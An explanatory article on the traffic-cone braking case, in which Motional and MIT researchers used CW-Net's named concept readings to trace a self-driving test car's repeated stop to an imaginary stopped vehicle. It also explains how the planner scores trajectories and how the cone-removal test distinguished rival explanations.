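# The traffic-cone braking case: how CW-Net showed why a self-driving car stopped

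## The stop beside the cone

The traffic-cone braking case comes from tests that the company Motional and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran on an experimental self-driving car. At one place on the test site, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the reason. But on a display in the car, the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone and ran the car again, it stopped at the same place, and the reading followed much the same pattern. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, concluded that the software that decides the car's path and speed had responded to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

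The reading came from CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), an addition to that software. CW-Net gives a probability for each of several types of driving situation and makes the car's choice of path depend on those probabilities. Each type, called a concept, has a human-readable name, such as "Close to cyclist" or ASV. The concept reading is the probability shown on the screen at a given moment.

The driver guessed that the cone had caused the stop, but the car stayed put after the team removed the cone, which rules that out. How far the same run supports the rival explanation, the imaginary vehicle, is harder to judge and depends partly on whether the explanation came before the test. Kenny and colleagues report that it did. The peak in ASV suggested another hypothesis, and the team removed the cone to test it. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article on Motional's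 website by one of the researchers, gives the reverse order, with the cone's removal first and the display's explanation second. The preprint's order makes for better evidence, because a hypothesis formed before the test can fail it.

### From sensors to brakes

Kenny and colleagues divide the car's driving software into three modules that work in sequence. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the car, the other road users, the map and the route. Planning uses that description to produce a trajectory, which is a path and the speeds at which to drive it. Control then makes the car follow the trajectory.

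Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead. The cameras and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) pick it up, and the perception system adds a vehicle at that position to its description of the scene. The motion planner, which sets the car's next path and speed, scores a number of possible paths and selects one that brings the car to a stop behind the van. The control system then applies the brakes. This cycle repeats as the car moves, so a decision to stop is a series of decisions, each based on a new description of the road.

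The motion planner in Motional's test car was a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training rather than rules written by engineers. It had learned from recordings of human drivers to prefer paths that a person would take. An engineer can see which path such a planner picked and how highly it scored, but can't tell from the score why the planner preferred it. Researchers call such a system a black box.

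Two more pieces of software affected whether and how the car followed this planner's output. The first, Lab2Car, made it possible to run a research planner on a real vehicle. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Lab2Car*, describe it as a wrapper that converts a rough trajectory from any planner into one that is safe, comfortable and physically possible for the car. (CW-Net is also a "wrapper", but it does an unrelated job inside the planner.) The second was a set of built-in, rule-based safety systems that could overrule the planner and force the car to stop.

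All this makes a stop hard to interpret from the driver's seat. Perception may have detected an object that is not there, the planner may have reacted badly to an accurate description of the scene, or a safety system may have overridden the planner. Even a correct stop can be misleading. In another test from the same series, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, yet the reading for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Kenny and colleagues later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have ended in a collision. The rule-based systems had stopped the car. The researchers attribute the stop at the cone to the planner itself.

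### Phantom braking

Drivers and engineers call what happened at the cone phantom braking, which is when an automated car brakes though nothing on the road calls for it. This can also endanger people outside the car, for instance because a car that stops without warning may block an emergency vehicle. MIT News' announcement of the research, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, opens with that example.

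The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has also investigated phantom braking, in an inquiry that ran from February 2022 to 29 June 2026. It covered braking while a driver-assistance system was switched on in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates. Typically, drivers complained that the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, and that they saw no vehicle ahead in the lane that could have caused it. Many of these drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop.

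NHTSA identified no collisions. Reports had become rare after Tesla changed its software in early 2022, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The document's only hint about the cause is that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

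Unlike these, Motional's car came to a full stop, and it did so repeatedly at the same spot. An investigator with thousands of complaints from scattered highways can look for patterns in them, but can seldom go back and change one thing about the road. Motional's team could remove the cone and drive the same stretch again.

### Who ran the tests, and what they could see

MIT's part of the work came from its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where Eoin Kenny, the lead author, was a postdoctoral researcher. The two senior authors were Julie Shah, an MIT professor of aeronautics and astronautics, and Momchil Tomov of Motional, who wrote the company's article. Seven of the nine authors were affiliated with Motional, including Laura Major, now its president and chief executive. Kenny also lists an internship at Motional in 2023 and 2024, during the MIT post.

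The first-hand evidence about the cone therefore comes from the people who built the planner and the explanation method. Motional has no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in its own planner, but Motional and MIT both have a reason to present CW-Net as the tool that found the fault, so the claims about what CW-Net contributed deserve the closest look.

Three people sat in the car during the tests. A trained safety driver at the wheel drove manually between tests and switched on the self-driving mode at the start of each one. The driver then monitored the car and was ready to take over if it drove unsafely. A support engineer loaded CW-Net onto the vehicle and set the destinations, and a researcher directed the testing.

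The dashboard display showed a map with the objects that perception had detected, the trajectory that the planner had selected drawn over it in green, and the concept readings beside it as percentages. Without these readings, the people on board could have compared the detected objects with the planned path and seen that the car was about to stop, but they would have had to guess how the objects and the path were connected.

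A safety driver makes guesses like this all the time, because the job is largely to anticipate the car. Psychologists and engineers use the term "mental model" for a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. A driver who thinks the car stops for cones will be ready for a stop at the next cone, but not on an empty stretch of road. CW-Net's stated aim is to bring the driver's mental model closer to what the planner is actually doing.

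The Rundown's September 2026 news article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports from the team's project page that drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them from the road. The page also describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, which the team tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner.

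### A planner likely to surprise

Kenny and colleagues describe the planner as highly experimental, and they chose it partly because it would produce as many surprising events as possible. It was not the software of a robotaxi in commercial service. Tomov calls it an earlier experimental version of Motional's planning system, with competitive performance but "notable gaps". In simulation it came close to the best entries in a public planning competition, though it did somewhat worse when it had to start from a standstill. The researchers saw that weakness as an opportunity because it gave their explanation method more misbehavior to explain.

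This was a sensible choice for the purpose, but it limits what one can infer from the stop. The case doesn't show how often Motional's cars, or self-driving cars in general, brake needlessly. Kenny and colleagues also chose to describe it as one of three "notable situations" in which they judged the explanations to have helped. Another involved the cyclist, and in the third the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high reading for "Close to another vehicle", and the car began to drive again after the driver moved it by hand away from some parked cars. The zone, like the cone, got the blame only because it was the most noticeable thing nearby.

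### Where it happened

Published accounts of the location appear to conflict. Kenny and colleagues write that all the tests took place on a closed course or private lot, at two sites, a large car park and an open test track. MIT News also mentions a private track. Tomov, however, writes that the team collected data both on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas, which could suggest that the car was braking for imaginary vehicles in city traffic.

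The Rundown reconciles them with the detail that a person drove the car manually while the team made the recordings on public roads. Those recordings were used in a later online study, in which participants watched driving situations and tried to predict what the car would do. The planner could not have stopped the car during manual driving, so the stop at the cone, which happened in self-driving mode, belongs to the tests on private ground. The researchers' statement that no vehicle was in front of the car is also easier to accept there, because they controlled the site and did not have to reconstruct passing traffic afterwards.

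### From preprint to *Nature*

The researchers posted the first preprint of their paper on 27 November 2024. Revised versions followed in December 2025 and June 2026, and *Nature* published the paper under its original title on 2 September 2026. MIT and Motional issued their announcements the same day.

The work changed between the 2024 version and the published paper, most visibly in its studies of how people respond to the explanations. The 2024 version reports one online study with 120 participants, which replayed the key events from the three situations, including the cone. According to The Rundown, the published paper has one online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 participants and compared CW-Net's explanations with information about speed and steering. The earlier and later results are not interchangeable, even where they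 support similar conclusions.

This account of the cone case relies on the 2024 preprint, the source of all its measurements, and on the authors' public statements. The sources agree on the central facts: the car stopped by the cone, the driver blamed the cone, the display showed a stopped vehicle as the reason, and the car stopped again when the cone was gone.

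## How the planner chooses to stop

In each planning cycle, the motion planner in Motional's test car scored 146 candidate trajectories and selected the one with the highest score. It had no separate command for stopping, so the car stopped when the highest-scoring trajectory ended in a standstill. Explaining a stop therefore requires explaining why a stopping trajectory scored higher than the others.

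This section describes the original planner, the neural network before the researchers added CW-Net. CW-Net replaced only the last scoring layer, so most of the components involved in the stop at the cone were already in the original planner.

### From a list of objects to a score

The planner's input, the scene context *s*, was the perception system's description of the road, without any camera images. Kenny and colleagues adapted the planner from DriveIRL, an earlier Motional design. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) lists the description's contents as the car's own speed, acceleration and steering, and the type, position, outline and speed of each other road user. The description also includes the planned route and a detailed map with lanes, road edges, crosswalks and speed limits. A stopped van is a rectangle with the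 label "vehicle" and a speed of zero. If the perception system adds a van that is not there, the planner has no camera image to check it against.

Four components turn this description into a decision.

The scene encoder *H* converts *s* into an embedding **h**, a list of numbers that summarises the scene for the later layers. Kenny and colleagues used an existing network for this, HiVT (hierarchical vector transformer), which Zhou, Ye and colleagues built to predict where road users will go next. HiVT represents a scene as a collection of small arrows, one for each recent step by a road user and one for each short piece of lane. It relates each road user to its neighbours and nearby lanes, combines the results across the whole scene, and predicts several possible paths for each road user. No one assigned a meaning such as "stopped vehicle ahead" to any of the numbers in **h**.

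The trajectory generator *G* supplies the candidates. A rule-based program makes 143 of them by drawing smooth paths to a set of points along the route. The other three come from HiVT, which predicts the future paths of the test car and other road users. DriveIRL's generator was simpler and applied a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to a moderate acceleration of 1.5 m/s². That set includes a quick stop even on an empty road. With the hardest braking, a car travelling at 5 metres per second can stop in one second, within 2.5 metres.

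The encoder *E* then combines each candidate with the scene. It produces an embedding **z**ᵢ that describes the road and candidate *i* together, so there are 146 of these in every cycle. Finally, the reward layer *R*, a small neural network, turns each **z**ᵢ into a single number, the reward *r*ᵢ. The rule for choosing is

$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{i}}, \qquad \hat{i} = \underset{i \in \{1,\dots,k\}}{\arg\max}\; r_i, \qquad r_i = R(E(\mathbf{h}, \tau_i))$$

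Here τᵢ is candidate *i* and *k* is the number of candidates, 146. "Arg max" means the value of *i* for which *r*ᵢ is largest. That value is *î*, and τ̂ is the trajectory the planner passes on.

Only the order of the rewards matters, so adding ten to each would change nothing. A stopping path can rank first because its own reward is high, or because something has lowered the reward of every path that keeps moving. A full stop requires slow paths to rank first repeatedly. In Heim and colleagues' road tests with Motional cars, the planner ran ten times a second, so a three-second stop would take about thirty decisions, and one stray score would hardly be noticeable.

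### Where the scores come from

Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving, using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a program learns behaviour that earns a high reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the inverse version as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, so the engineer doesn't have to specify the reward by hand. This suits driving, because people find it easier to show how much room to leave a slow van than to write a formula for it.

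Phan-Minh and colleagues' training procedure works as follows. For each recorded moment, the generator produces its candidates, and the safe candidate closest to what the human actually did counts as the right answer, τ*. The rewards give it a probability:

$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp r(\tau)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates. For example, if the only candidates are "keep going", "slow down" and "stop", with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the human stopped, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward for "stop" in similar scenes and lower the rewards for the alternatives. Kenny and colleagues also kept the procedure's extra weighting of examples that the network gets badly wrong, which is meant to keep common situations from outweighing rare ones.

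The reward therefore measures how closely a path resembles human driving. *R* contains no written rule to brake for a stopped vehicle or a cone. If people in the recordings stopped behind stationary vehicles, stopping paths will earn high rewards in scenes with similar embeddings, even if the similarity has nothing to do with a vehicle.

That is a known weakness of learning by imitation. When a human brakes for one reason, many other things are also true of the scene, and a network can learn to respond to any of them. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes how two other planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, counter it during training by deleting the vehicle ahead or hiding the car's own state in some examples, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on either.

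DriveIRL had more data, about 556 hours from central Las Vegas, and its scores were easier to interpret. Its network used six features that engineers had defined, including the time to a possible collision and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The final reward was a weighted sum of the six feature scores, so an engineer could check which feature had counted against a path. Without the time-to-collision feature, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. Kenny and colleagues' version uses HiVT's embedding to describe the traffic and computes its reward from **z**ᵢ, which isn't divided into named features.

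### The planner in simulation

Before the road tests, Kenny and colleagues ran the original planner on nuPlan, a public benchmark from Motional. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). In these closed-loop tests, the simulated car continued from wherever the planner's choices took it, rather than returning to the human driver's recorded path at every step.

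| Situation | Scenarios | Progress relative to the human driver | Score for avoiding at-fault collisions | Distance from the human's path at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 968 | 94% | 91% | 0.78 m |
| Slowing from high speed | 1,099 | 99% | 94% | 0.93 m |
| Starting from rest | 919 | 74% | 80% | 1.25 m |

Kenny and colleagues treat the collision scores as the share of runs without a collision, so about 80% of the starts from rest had no at-fault collision. The figure is approximate because a run can also score half a point on nuPlan's metric.

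The researchers' comparison with the best entries in the nuPlan competition is hard to check because it gives separate measures rather than the combined score that decided the ranking. The comparison is also dated. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists a combined score of 94.3 out of 100 for a recent planner that pairs learning with rule-based refinement, and 90.0 for a textbook method with no learning.

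The poor starts from rest are more informative. nuPlan's object lists come from an offline system that can use later sensor data to correct earlier detections, so they contain few errors. False detections are therefore unlikely to explain why the planner hesitates to move off. One possible cause is what *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes as the inertia problem. In most recorded moments of human driving, a stopped car stays stopped, and a network that receives the car's speed learns this pattern. Another learned planner, Urban Driver, had similar trouble when Heim and colleagues tested it on a private track. It repeatedly got stuck after stopping, and they decided not to take it onto public roads.

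A weakness like this could have helped keep the test car stopped beside the cone, but it does not explain why the car began to brake there.

### Between the planner and the brakes

The Lab2Car wrapper uses the winning trajectory as a sketch for the one the car will drive. It fits a smooth curve to the sketch and sets limits around the curve, based on the edges of the drivable area and the detected road users and their predicted movements. A solver then searches for the final trajectory within these limits.

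Lab2Car can itself stop the car. In its most cautious setting, the car steers around a road user between two and four metres from the curve, but must stay behind one closer than two metres. Heim and colleagues tested this setting with Urban Driver in 1,602 simulated lane-following scenarios and compared it with a setting that used only the map. The cautious setting reduced front collisions from 0.063 to 0.010 per scenario, but also reduced the average distance travelled from 214 to 112 metres. Kenny and colleagues do not state which setting they used, so it is unclear how much control Lab2Car had over stopping their car.

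The built-in safety systems, which stopped the car for the cyclist, were a further layer with rules of their own.

### Where an unneeded stop can begin

An unneeded stop can start with a false detection, a misleading embedding, a poor set of candidates, a wrong score or an override by the safety systems. In each case, a driver without a display would feel the car slow down for no visible reason. The dashboard map narrows the possibilities, because the driver can compare the detected objects with the planner's green path.

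When a detection is false, the planner may still be working correctly. It receives a list that includes a vehicle and stops for that vehicle. The driver would see an object on the map where the road is empty, and a green path that ends behind it.

In an override, by contrast, the planner's green path continues along the road while the car brakes. A limit imposed by the Lab2Car wrapper would produce the same mismatch, and Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the sketch with the final trajectory to find out when the wrapper has masked the planner's behaviour. An override can also begin with a false detection, in which case the map would show the object too.

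The remaining faults lie inside the planner. The embedding may be misleading, so that the network represents the scene much as it represents scenes in which people stopped, even though the object list is correct. The set of candidate paths may be poor, in which case a stop can win even with sound scoring, because every path that keeps moving is worse. Kenny and colleagues traced another case of phantom braking to the trajectory generator. DriveIRL's generator used only the car's state, the route and the map, so a fault in a generator of that kind could easily recur at the same spot, whatever the traffic. Finally, the score may be wrong, so that *R* ranks the stop above a good path despite an adequate embedding, perhaps because the training recordings contained too few similar situations.

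From the driver's seat these three look alike, because in each case the map shows a clear road and the green path stops short. An engineer with the recorded data can do more to tell them apart. Look ran sixteen textbook planners on the output of the perception system in UniAD, a well-known learned driving model. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 simulated runs in which UniAD's own planner hit a car, so the fault in those 31 crashes lay with the planner and not with perception. An engineer could use the same kind of swap to investigate a needless stop. Plotting all 146 candidates would show whether the generator had produced a reasonable way forward. It is much harder to tell a misleading embedding from a wrong score, because **z**ᵢ is only a row of unlabelled numbers.

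## How CW-Net puts named concepts into the decision

CW-Net adds named concepts to the last step of the planner's calculation. Kenny and colleagues replaced the reward layer *R*, which had scored each embedding **z**ᵢ directly, with two small neural networks. The first, a concept classifier *C*, converts **z**ᵢ into a short list of concept outputs, **c**ᵢ, with one entry for each named driving situation. The second, a new reward layer *R′*, then scores the candidate trajectory from **c**ᵢ alone.

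The scene encoder *H*, the trajectory generator *G* and the encoder *E* are frozen, meaning they keep their existing weights. According to MIT News, the method leaves the original model unaltered, which is true of these three components but not of *R*.

Each planning cycle runs as before until *E* has produced an embedding for each of the 146 candidates. With eight concepts, *C* reduces each embedding to eight numbers, and *R′* turns those eight numbers into a reward, *r′*ᵢ. The wrapped planner then chooses by almost the same rule as the original:

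$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{i}}, \qquad \hat{i} = \underset{i \in \{1,\dots,k\}}{\arg\max}\; r'_i, \qquad r'_i = R'(C(E(\mathbf{h}, \tau_i)))$$

*R′* has no access to the map, the detected objects or the embedding itself. Two candidates with identical concept outputs would get identical rewards, however different their paths. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the explanations causally faithful, meaning that they identify what actually produced the decision.

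The raw outputs of *C* are logits, numbers on an unlimited scale that a standard function converts into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept such as ASV, the function is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c}}$$

so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 1.4 means about 80%. The people in the car saw the probabilities, but as the preprint defines **c**ᵢ, *R′* works from the logits. The two carry nearly the same information, although a difference that matters to *R′* can be hard to see on a display. Logits of 4.6 and 6.9, for example, correspond to 99% and 99.9%.

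### The eight concepts

Kenny and colleagues trained versions of CW-Net on two datasets, and only one of these includes ASV. It has eight concepts:

| Concept | When the label applies |
|---|---|
| Left | The car is turning left |
| Right | The car is turning right |
| Straight | The car is driving straight |
| Stopped | The car is stationary |
| Slow | The car is moving slowly |
| ASV | The car is approaching stopped vehicles |
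| Intersection | The car is at an intersection |
| Close to another vehicle | The car is within 3 metres of another vehicle |

The probabilities for left, right and straight add up to 100%, as do those for stopped and slow. Since the list has no "fast", Kenny and colleagues say that "slow" means the car is moving. The other three concepts are independent of one another, so the readings for ASV and "Intersection" can both be high.

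The other dataset has ten concepts, including pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights, stop signs and pick-up and drop-off zones, but not ASV. The runs at the cone must therefore have used a version of CW-Net trained on the eight-concept dataset, and the cyclist test a version trained on the ten-concept one.

Neither list contains a traffic cone, so any effect the cone had on the scores would have had to pass through one of the eight concepts, and the display would have shown it under that concept's name. For instance, a cone might have changed the embedding and raised ASV. A high ASV reading therefore could not rule out the cone, and neither could the lack of a "cone" reading, because CW-Net had no cone concept. The team needed to remove the cone to find out whether it mattered.

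### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and so is the reward rule. Suppose that there are only three candidates and that *R′* uses only two of the concepts:

$$r' = 1 - |\text{STOPPED} - \text{ASV}|$$

The reward is highest when the two probabilities match. A path that stops scores well if the scene looks like an approach to a stopped vehicle, and a path that keeps moving scores well if it doesn't.

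| Candidate | STOPPED | ASV | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

"Stop" has the highest reward, so the car stops, and the display shows ASV at 80%. If ASV were zero for all three candidates and everything else stayed the same, the rewards would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the car would carry on. So in this example the car stops because of ASV, whether or not there is a vehicle on the road.

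The display shows only the winning candidate's readings. If "slow" wins in one cycle and "stop" in the next, the displayed ASV reading can rise from 70% to 80% even though the scene hasn't changed. A peak in a graph of ASV shortly before a stop may therefore come partly from a change in the scene and partly from a change of winner.

The real *R′* is also much harder to interpret than this rule. It is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that can combine the concepts in complicated ways. For example, ASV might raise the reward of a stopping path at one speed and hardly affect it at another. The readings are the inputs to the final score, but they don't show how much each one raised or lowered it. An engineer could find out by changing one concept output at a time and recalculating the rewards, as in the example.

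### Training on labels and on the planner's own choices

*C* and *R′* start out knowing nothing about driving, so the researchers had to train them. They did this with two objectives at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}}\right)$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that training tries to make small. The concept loss measures how well *C* reproduces the labels in the dataset. For the eight concepts, and for a single example, it comes to

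$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{steering}} + \ell_{\text{speed}}}{2} + \frac{\ell_{\text{ASV}} + \ell_{\text{intersection}} + \ell_{\text{close}}}{3}\right)$$

Here each $\ell$ is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that *C* gave to the correct label. If *C* gives ASV a probability of 80%, $\ell_{\text{ASV}}$ is 0.22 when the car was approaching a stopped vehicle and 1.61 when it was not. ASV accounts for a sixth of the concept loss and a twelfth of the total, ignoring the extra weight on difficult examples that the researchers carried over from the original planner's training.

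The trajectory loss makes the wrapped planner copy the original one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}} = -\log P(\tau_o)$$

where $\tau_o$ is the candidate that the original planner chose, and *P* turns the new rewards into probabilities just as in the original planner's training. In the invented example, "stop" has a probability of 40%. If the original planner had also chosen to stop, training would push that figure up.

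CW-Net's training differs from the original planner's only in which choice counts as correct. The original planner learned to imitate human drivers, whereas CW-Net learns to choose what the original planner chose, even if a human would have done something else. Copying the planner is better for an explanation method because a wrapper that corrected the planner's mistakes would drive better but could not help anyone understand them.

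Because *E* is frozen, training can't add missing information to the embedding, so *C* can only detect a concept if the embedding already contains some trace of it. On the held-out test data, the cyclist concept scored zero on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its positive results are correct. ASV did better, although only about one in five of its positive results was correct. Kenny and colleagues argue that such failures are useful, because if *C* can't find a concept, the planner probably doesn't represent it well either. That is plausible for cyclists, given the planner's missing input features. But a poor result can also come from too few labelled examples or from the training of *C*, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

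Published figures for the amount of training data differ. The preprint gives 500,000 recorded moments for the dataset with eight concepts and 3 million for the one with ten. Each moment comes with another 141 trajectories, and Kenny and colleagues multiply by this number to get 70.5 million and 423 million training items. MIT News, which describes the later, published version of the work, reports 130 million examples of scenes. If that figure also counts 141 trajectories for each moment, which is a guess, it corresponds to about 920,000 recorded moments. The multiplied totals overstate the variety of the data, because all the trajectories attached to one moment share the same road and traffic. The 70.5 million items behind the ASV concept contain only 500,000 views of the road.

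### How closely the wrapped planner copies the original

Forcing every decision through eight numbers could have changed how the car drives. Kenny and colleagues checked for this on the 5% of the data they kept out of training. They report a "ranker accuracy" of 94% with eight concepts and 95% with ten. Ranker accuracy is probably the share of cases in which the wrapped planner ranked the original planner's choice first. Picking at random from that many candidates would succeed less than 1% of the time.

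At 94% agreement, the two planners would disagree on roughly two of the thirty or so decisions in a three-second stop. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, since some of the 146 candidates are probably almost the same.

The simulations support this. The researchers ran the wrapped planner and the original through the same 2,986 nuPlan scenarios. When following a lane, both avoided at-fault collisions at the same rate. The largest difference on any measure was in starts from rest. After ten seconds, the wrapped planner was on average 4.61 metres from the human driver's position, compared with 4.67 metres for the original. This 1.3% difference favours the wrapped planner and is slightly more than the "less than 1%" that Kenny and colleagues state. The wrapped planner also kept the original's weakness in starts from rest.

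These are averages over many situations, so they can't establish that the two planners would agree at one particular spot on a test site. But the wrapped planner was driving when the car stopped at the cone, so its concept outputs belong to the system that made the decision, even if the original planner would have acted differently. A run with *R* back in place would have tested directly whether the original planner would have stopped there too.

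### A variant that leaves the driving alone

Kenny and colleagues also built a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the original reward layer *R* still chooses the trajectory. A concept classifier alongside it takes the same embeddings and produces readings for the display, but sends nothing back to the planner.

The parallel version is simpler, and it can't change how the car drives because it doesn't touch the planner. But its readings may have little to do with the decision. Setting ASV to zero made the car carry on in the invented example, whereas here the same change would only alter the number on the display, and the car would still stop. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be less faithful to the planner's reasoning, but argue that such explanations are often accurate in practice.

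A driver couldn't tell the two versions apart, because both show concept names with percentages. The preprint states in a footnote that the parallel version was in use when the car kept stopping near the parked cars. The reading for "Close to another vehicle" therefore could not have caused those stops. At most, it showed that the embedding contained information about nearby vehicles, which *R* may or may not have used. The evidence that the parked cars mattered comes mainly from what happened when the driver moved away from them. (The list with "Close to another vehicle" has no entry for pick-up zones either, so the display could not have confirmed the driver's first guess.)

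The footnote applies only to that case. Kenny and colleagues present the stop at the cone as an example of their main design, in which the planner has to use the concept outputs to score every candidate.

### History: prototypes and bottlenecks

CW-Net combines two earlier ideas. One is the concept bottleneck, in which a network first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Researchers were already using versions of this in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach for modern networks. In one test, a network graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first estimating ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and did slightly better than a standard network. In another, a network identified bird species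 from 112 attributes with an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for a standard network. A user could correct a concept by hand and see how the answer changed, which is the same operation as setting ASV to zero in the invented example.

Naming a concept doesn't guarantee that the network responds to the thing named. In the same year, a group at Duke University replaced one standard part of an image-recognition network so that a single neuron responded to each chosen concept. When the researchers gave it a picture of an orange sunset, the neuron for "bed" responded strongly in the early layers because the network associated warm colours with beds, according to Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*.

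Koh and colleagues trained their networks with the concepts built in. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add a bottleneck to an already trained network, which is closer to what CW-Net does. The results depended heavily on the task. With only eight concepts, their model was almost as good as the original at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. But on a set of pictures with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, even with 170 concepts. Adding a second path that bypassed the concepts brought it back to 68%. CW-Net's main design has no such path, so everything *R′* needs to rank the candidates has to fit into the concept outputs.

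The other idea is the prototype, and it came from the same MIT laboratory. In 2023, Kenny, Tucker and Shah, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net. It also goes around an existing network, but it compares the current situation with specific examples that a person has picked, such as a typical left turn. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the measure of similarity as

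$$\text{sim}(z, p) = \log\left(\frac{(z-p)^2 + 1}{(z-p)^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

where *z* is the network's encoding of the current situation, *p* is its encoding of the example, and ε is a small constant. The similarity is large when the two encodings coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. PW-Net adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each action. In a simple car-racing game, it earned about as much reward as the network it was wrapped around, 220.7 points against 219.6. Choosing good examples by hand takes expertise, however, and Vamshi and Yang developed a way to select them automatically.

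CW-Net replaces the individual examples with types of situation. Kenny and colleagues consider this more robust, but CW-Net can indicate only that the place beside the cone resembled training scenes labelled ASV, not which scenes or how it resembled them. A display based on prototypes could have shown the people in the car a recorded scene, and they might have noticed what it had in common with the place beside the cone. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two methods in future work.

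Research on concept bottlenecks has since grown quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 publications, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. A group that again includes Julie Shah has proposed a successor to CW-Net, called CCW-Net, in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026). They developed it after noting that a network can predict concepts accurately without its decisions depending on the right ones. CCW-Net can represent each concept by several numbers instead of one. Their combined size indicates whether the concept is present, and their pattern can describe the form it takes, so the layer that makes the decision can receive different numbers for two different left turns, for example.

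## The test with the cone removed

The car stopped reliably beside the traffic cone. ASV peaked shortly before the stop, which suggested an alternative to the driver's explanation, that the car might be reacting to an imaginary vehicle. The team then removed the cone and ran the car over the same stretch again. It stopped in the same place, and the ASV and speed curves were almost the same as before.

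The removal test repeated the run with only the cone removed from the road. The car should have driven on if the cone was responsible for the earlier stop, but stopped again if the planner was responding to a non-existent vehicle for reasons unrelated to the cone.

### Four explanations of the stop

Other explanations were possible besides the driver's and the researchers'. The planner might have mistaken the cone itself for a stopped vehicle, in which case the driver was right that the cone caused the stop but wrong about why. Or the stop might have begun in a part of the software that doesn't use the concepts, such as the trajectory generator, the Lab2Car wrapper or the rule-based safety systems.

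| Explanation | With the cone | Without the cone |
|---|---|---|
| The cone stopped the car as a cone | Stop; no particular reason for ASV to peak | No stop |
| The planner mistook the cone for a stopped vehicle | Stop; ASV peaks | No stop; no ASV peak |
| The planner took something else at that place for a stopped vehicle | Stop; ASV peaks | Stop; ASV peaks |
| The stop began outside the concept layer | Stop; ASV may or may not peak | Stop, if the outside cause is still there; ASV may or may not peak |
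| **What happened** | Stop; ASV peaked | Stop; ASV peaked |

The first stop fits all four explanations. The ASV peak is some evidence against the idea that the car recognized the cone as a cone and stopped for it, because that wouldn't explain why a vehicle reading rose. The peak doesn't rule out that idea, though, because CW-Net had no concept for cones.

The peak does not show whether the planner mistook the cone or something else for a vehicle, because either mistake would produce the same reading. The display shows the concept but not the object or patch of road that raised its probability.

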